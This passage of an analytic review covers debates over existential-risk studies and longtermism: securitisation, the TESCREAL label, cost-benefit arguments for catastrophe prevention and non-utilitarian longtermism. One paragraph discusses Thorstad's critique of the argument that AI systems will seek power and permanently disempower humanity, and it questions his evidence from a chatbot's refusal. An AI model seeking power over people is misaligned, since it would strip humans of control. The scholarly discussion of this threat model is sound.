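*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) cites Cremer and Kemp twice but never mentions the techno-utopian approach. Tom Hobson worked at Kemp's research centre in Cambridge, and Olaf Corry at the University of Leeds. They were responding to Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar who in 2020 proposed treating humanity's survival as a matter of security, much as governments treat the survival of the state.

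Sears used securitisation theory, which explains how an issue comes to count as a security matter. In this theory, a leader declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence, and uses the threat to justify measures that normal politics would not allow. Usually, the valuable thing is a nation and the threat is an enemy. Sears replaced the nation with humanity and the enemy with existential risks. Hobson and Corry argue that both substitutions are dangerous.

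Hobson and Corry begin with the word "humanity", which presents billions of people as a single vulnerable population, although some people do far more than others to create extreme risks, and some are far more exposed to them. They cite Cremer and Kemp on this point. For example, a poor, low-lying country may have emitted very little and still stand to lose most of its territory to climate change. If a government claims to act for humanity, it becomes harder for the people of that country to say that their interests differ from those of the countries doing the protecting. Hobson and Corry add that people have used "humanity" and "civilisation" to exclude those they called savages.

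The other substitution replaces threats with risks. A threat is direct and close, whereas a risk is a condition that might make harm possible later. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in ten years, governments might take emergency powers to deflect it, but they would have no excuse to keep those powers once it had passed. The danger that someone might one day engineer a deadly virus never goes away, so emergency powers justified by it need never end. Hobson and Corry again cite Cremer and Kemp here, who criticize the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discusses in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis".

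The two problems make each other worse. In a world of unequal states, the powerful ones will probably decide what protecting humanity requires. If the danger is permanent and the measures are exceptional, those states could pursue their own interests in everybody's name for as long as they liked. Hobson and Corry leave open whether Sears's framework would produce the collective action that global dangers require or erode normal politics.

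Hobson and Corry's argument does not depend on the three pillars. A government could abuse the language of survival even if every researcher in the field rejected total utilitarianism and transhumanism, so the warning is more general than Cremer and Kemp's. Separating ethics from science would also do little to prevent such abuse. The weakness is that Hobson and Corry give no case in which a government used existential risk in this way. Cremer and Kemp's example of the American president's nuclear powers comes closest, but the fear behind those powers was mainly of a rival state, the traditional kind of threat.

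### TESCREAL

A rival label appeared while this one was spreading. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres set it out in "The TESCREAL Bundle", which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. The acronym covers seven ideologies:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early and largely libertarian form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machines more intelligent than humans will suddenly transform the world
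- cosmism, the ambition to spread through the universe and merge with technology
- rationalism, meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They traced the motive to these seven ideologies, and the ideologies to the British and American eugenics movements of the twentieth century. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition survive among people building AI today.

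Cremer and Kemp make no such claim about ancestry. The closest they come is a worry that enhancing human bodies could create a biological caste system with an enhanced elite at the top. Their main complaint is that researchers mix contested values with the study of risk and then use poor methods. They therefore want more people to take part in deciding which risks to accept, while Gebru and Torres want engineers to give up general systems and build tools for defined tasks, which they can test for safety. If a representative assembly of citizens voted to build artificial general intelligence, that would satisfy Cremer and Kemp's demand for a fair procedure, but Gebru and Torres would still object because they believe nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose.

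TESCREAL and "techno-utopian approach" both originated in Torres's earlier work with Beard and with Kemp, so TESCREAL is a related label rather than an example of critics adopting the other. It remained in use after the debates of 2024. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) describes plans for an institute to oppose the ideologies that TESCREAL names.

The main objection to TESCREAL is that it is supposed to explain the pursuit of artificial general intelligence but groups people who disagree about that pursuit. Some transhumanists want the technology as soon as possible, while many effective altruists and rationalists think it could kill everyone and want to slow it down. Other effective altruists spend their careers on malaria or factory farming and have no interest in posthumans. A belief's origins also don't show that it is wrong or that the people who hold it today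 share their predecessors' prejudices. Huxley's support for eugenics is a reason to look for those prejudices in later transhumanists, but critics still need evidence of them.

Gebru and Torres can reply that they are describing a historical network. The same people often moved between these communities, took money from the same donors and imagined similar futures, and a network can have influence even if its members quarrel. This is a fair defence of the history, but it doesn't justify attributing one member's views to another, which a seven-part acronym encourages people to do.

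Cremer and Kemp's label is less open to this objection than TESCREAL, which mostly refers to movements. Their label refers to beliefs, and a reader can check whether a given work relies on those beliefs. The objection applies fully, however, when critics use "techno-utopian" for everyone who works on existential risk, or for everyone who takes money from the same donors.

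## The dispute over values in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 longtermists had published much fuller answers than they had given on the forum. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a 608-page volume from Oxford University Press, collects essays by supporters and critics. Several contributors ask how much of the case for preventing catastrophes still holds without total utilitarianism. One chapter answers Cremer and Kemp's charge most directly, though it doesn't cite them.

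### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They concede to critics that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and that a policy based on it would demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it. They instead use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use in areas such as road safety.

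They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for artificial intelligence, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

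Shulman and Thornley then propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To value this reduction in dollars, they use the "value of a statistical life", which officials estimate from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to slightly reduce their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's figures range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest figure, and assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years.

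| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American lives saved, on average | 0.055 percentage points × 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, at a discount of 7% a year | ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |
| Share going to Americans already alive | × 80% | $517 billion |

The programme is therefore worth its cost even without counting benefits to future people or foreigners. Under the assumptions they find more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit to Americans is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

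The figure of 0.1 points is the argument's weak point because Shulman and Thornley don't derive it from anything. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even for living Americans if it lowers the risk by about 0.077 points, or about 4% of the decade's risk. That seems achievable, but if the true risk were a tenth of what Ord's estimates imply, the programme would have to remove more than 40% of it to break even. The argument doesn't depend on the disputed values, but it still relies on the kind of guesswork about probabilities that Cremer and Kemp also objected to.

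The case for the pandemic part of the programme is stronger because it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

The AI part of the estimate is more open to dispute. Without Ord's 10% for AI, the risk per decade falls from 1.85% to about 0.8%. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a leading argument for worrying about AI, that systems with almost any goal will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He replies that money would also help with many of a philosopher's goals, yet few philosophers would rob a bank, since they also care about other people and the law. For the argument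 to work, AI systems must be willing to permanently disempower humanity to gain power.

The logical point is good, but Thorstad's evidence that AI systems will have such scruples is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A chatbot's answer to an ethical question is a poor guide to what a more capable system would do while pursuing a task. Either way, a total utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism could take the same side in this dispute.

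### What this leaves to longtermism

Shulman and Thornley still see a role for longtermism. Some projects would do little for people alive today but a lot for humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge would save too few lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but governments sometimes also count what citizens will pay to uphold their moral commitments, such as preserving a wilderness they never expect to visit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should try to persuade their fellow citizens, and should not press governments, even in private, to go beyond what citizens are willing to pay.

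Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by accepting these terms. The best measures against existential risk already pass the ordinary test, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance would cut the total by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system has already halved the second chance, the same research cuts the total by only a quarter of a percentage point.

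This applies the convergence argument from the forum to government spending, and it has a similar limit because it works only for events that kill people. A permanent tyranny or a lasting halt to technological progress might kill nobody, so calculating lives saved doesn't help with the cases where Cremer and Kemp said the real disagreement lay.

Cost-benefit analysis also falls short of the public deliberation that Cremer and Kemp wanted, because officials infer people's preferences from wages and purchases without having to ask them. A policy that fails a cost-benefit test can still be democratic, since elected governments often pass safety rules that cost more than they are worth. Shulman and Thornley have shown that people alive today have good reason to fund much of what longtermists want, but having a reason to fund it does not give them a say in the decision.

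### Longtermism without total utilitarianism

In 2021 Cremer and Kemp called the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism weak "for now". The 2025 volume contains several attempts to improve it.

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen start from the view that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. On this view, it is hard to benefit people in the distant future, because what we do today changes which people will exist. The exception would be people alive now who are still alive then. If a treatment stopped ageing and left only the 0.13% yearly risk of death that Americans face at 30, life expectancy would be about 770 years. For someone who would otherwise live another 50 years, an 8% chance that the treatment works is enough to put most of their expected years of life more than a century away.

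That yields only a weak form of the view. For the strong form, Gustafsson and Kosonen require 10,000 times as many expected years after the first century as within it. Even if the treatment were certain to work, the yearly risk of death would have to fall to one in a million. Freezing the brain for later revival doesn't meet the requirement either, so they turn to uploading, or scanning a brain and running it as a computer simulation. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would preserve what matters in a person's survival. The argument relies on technologies that transhumanists have long hoped for instead of on total utilitarianism, so it does little to answer the charge that longtermism rests on unusual ideas.

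Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, make more modest assumptions. They assume only that doing good should be one important consideration in judging institutions, alongside justice, freedom and democracy, and they suggest that some of those values may independently support concern for the long term. They also reject the idea that longtermists typically want to fill the future with digital minds. They report one estimate that, even if humanity never leaves the Earth, the expected number of future people is 10^14, or about 10,000 for each person alive today.

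But they distinguish "medium" longtermism, which covers the next few thousand years, from a "full" version that covers millions. The full version needs more contested premises. One is that the world is better if it contains more happy people, which is close to total utilitarianism again. Another is that the risk of extinction will become very low after the next century or so. If Ord's one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would have about one chance in 9,000 of lasting 5,000 years, and distant generations would hardly affect the calculation.

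Other contributors think that non-utilitarian ethics counts against strong longtermism. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, finds longtermism "in large part, incompatible" with contractualism, which asks whether we can justify our actions to each individual they affect. *Longtermism and aggregation* finds that each future person has only an extremely weak claim to our help, so the case for longtermism depends on adding up a vast number of weak claims, and many people who reject utilitarianism doubt that we may do that. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, but still thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now.

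Two other works suggest that much remained to be done. Greaves and Tarsney observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument supports "only a rather minimal form of the thesis". Floris (2026) notes in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that philosophers have mostly discussed longtermism within consequentialism and have said less about what it means for duty-based ethics. The non-utilitarian case for taking future generations seriously is now quite good, but the case for strong longtermism, which Cremer and Kemp were discussing, still looks weak without some way of adding up enormous numbers of lives.

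In *Summary thread*, a forum discussion where contributors outlined their chapters, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that extinction may not deserve the special place longtermists give it, even for someone who adds up future lives. If a catastrophe kills 10% of people and the population soon recovers, few future lives are lost. If the population stays 10% smaller forever, 10% of all future lives are lost too, and preventing the catastrophe does as much long-term good per present life saved as preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden looked at three models of population growth. When a disaster kills people but spares buildings and machines, only the Malthusian model clearly predicts a recovery. When it destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the models does. These results from economics give some support to Cremer and Kemp's complaint about assuming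 full recovery.

### Surviving and flourishing

The choice of values matters less in Shulman and Thornley's argument, but it becomes more important again in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse.

MacAskill separates "surviving", which means avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment this century, from "flourishing", which means how good the future is if we survive. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, but the future we then get is only 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk to survival would raise our chance of getting that future by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible would raise its value from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where we survive, a gain of 72%. By this measure, flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as surviving.

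The result depends heavily on the 10%, which is a judgement about values. Someone who would be happy with a free, prosperous and peaceful world might think that we are on course for 90% of the best feasible future. Removing the risk to survival would then gain 18%, and perfecting the future only 8%. This person and someone who accepts the 10% figure have opposite priorities, even though they agree on every fact about the risk of extinction.

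Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the second person is probably too easily satisfied. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live more or less as they please, with little suffering among animals, that could still lose most of its potential value through one mistake. It may be too small if total utilitarianism is right, since a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than a future confined to our solar system. Its people might also mistreat digital minds, or fill it with blissful beings who lack friendship and knowledge. In a simple model, they multiply the scores of five independent qualities, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, because a single low score makes the whole product low.

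MacAskill doesn't mention Cremer and Kemp in the introduction to the series, but he anticipates something like their objection. He denies endorsing any narrow ideal, "as past utopian visions have often done", and says we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He wants humanity to aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral outlooks can thrive and people make major decisions by careful reflection. He also says that readers need not be consequentialists, and admits that nobody yet knows how easy it is to improve the long-run future. He regards this uncertainty as the strongest objection to his view.

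Viatopia resembles Ord's Long Reflection, but it also requires that many moral outlooks already be thriving when the reflection happens. Cremer and Kemp should find that an improvement. Their question about who takes part in the reflection remains, however, and if MacAskill is right, much more depends on the answer.

### What people say about extinction and future lives

Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Nadira Faber, who asked people whether human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that almost wiped out humanity. Only 23% said yes. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

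Longtermists can fairly say that many people come to share their concern once they think about the future. But the 77% were responding to a wonderful future that the researchers had stipulated. They weren't saying that they expected such a future or that it would require advanced technology. A person can also think extinction uniquely bad because it would end art, science or a family line, without caring about total well-being.

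A 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues bears more directly on total utilitarianism, one of the three pillars. Its respondents tended to judge that creating happy people is good. Total utilitarians agree, but they also make the much stronger claim that enough additional happy lives can outweigh almost any loss to the living.

The 2025 volume adds four studies by Schubert, Caviola, Julian Savulescu and Faber, which the researchers describe in *Summary thread*. In the first, Americans chose between a charity for their compatriots and one for whoever in the world needed the money most. The further in the future the recipients lived, the more people favoured the global charity. Some people might have doubted that the United States would still exist, so in the second study the researchers told some participants to assume it would. The effect shrank but remained. The third study found a similar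 pattern for local communities and families.

These results suggest that people become less partial when they think about distant generations, but they don't show that people care about those generations as much as about the living. In the fourth study, people who favoured their compatriots also tended to favour people alive today. None of the questions concerns posthuman lives, so a person could give the most longtermist answer to every one and still reject transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp's guess that few people accept all three pillars remains plausible but unconfirmed.

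### How critics word the charge now

Most philosophers who criticise these ideas now criticise longtermism by name, and often only one of its premises. Curran objects to adding up weak claims, and Riedener objects to caring equally about everyone at every time. Neither objection depends on a term for a wider outlook, and a longtermist who dislikes transhumanism still has to answer both.

Writers outside analytic philosophy use "longtermism" more broadly. An essay from global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, calls it a "doctrine" that has moved from speculative philosophy into philanthropy, technology ethics and the governance of AI. The essay treats longtermism as a movement with money and influence, much as Cremer and Kemp treated the techno-utopian approach. The word then covers both an ethical thesis and the institutions that promote it, so readers can easily mistake an objection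 to one for an objection to the other.

TESCREAL is still used more in public debate, largely because of Torres. It suits critics of the AI industry better than "techno-utopian approach" does, since founders and investors might belong to the communities it names. Cremer and Kemp's label has lasted mainly in writing about existential risk as a field, including their 2024 chapter. It is useful there because, unlike "longtermism", it also covers transhumanism. The two labels also call for different arguments. Schmidt and Barrett, for instance, defend a longtermism that looks a few thousand years ahead and is based on better institutions. A critic of longtermism would have to answer them, but very little of Cremer and Kemp's case against the techno-utopian approach would apply to their view.
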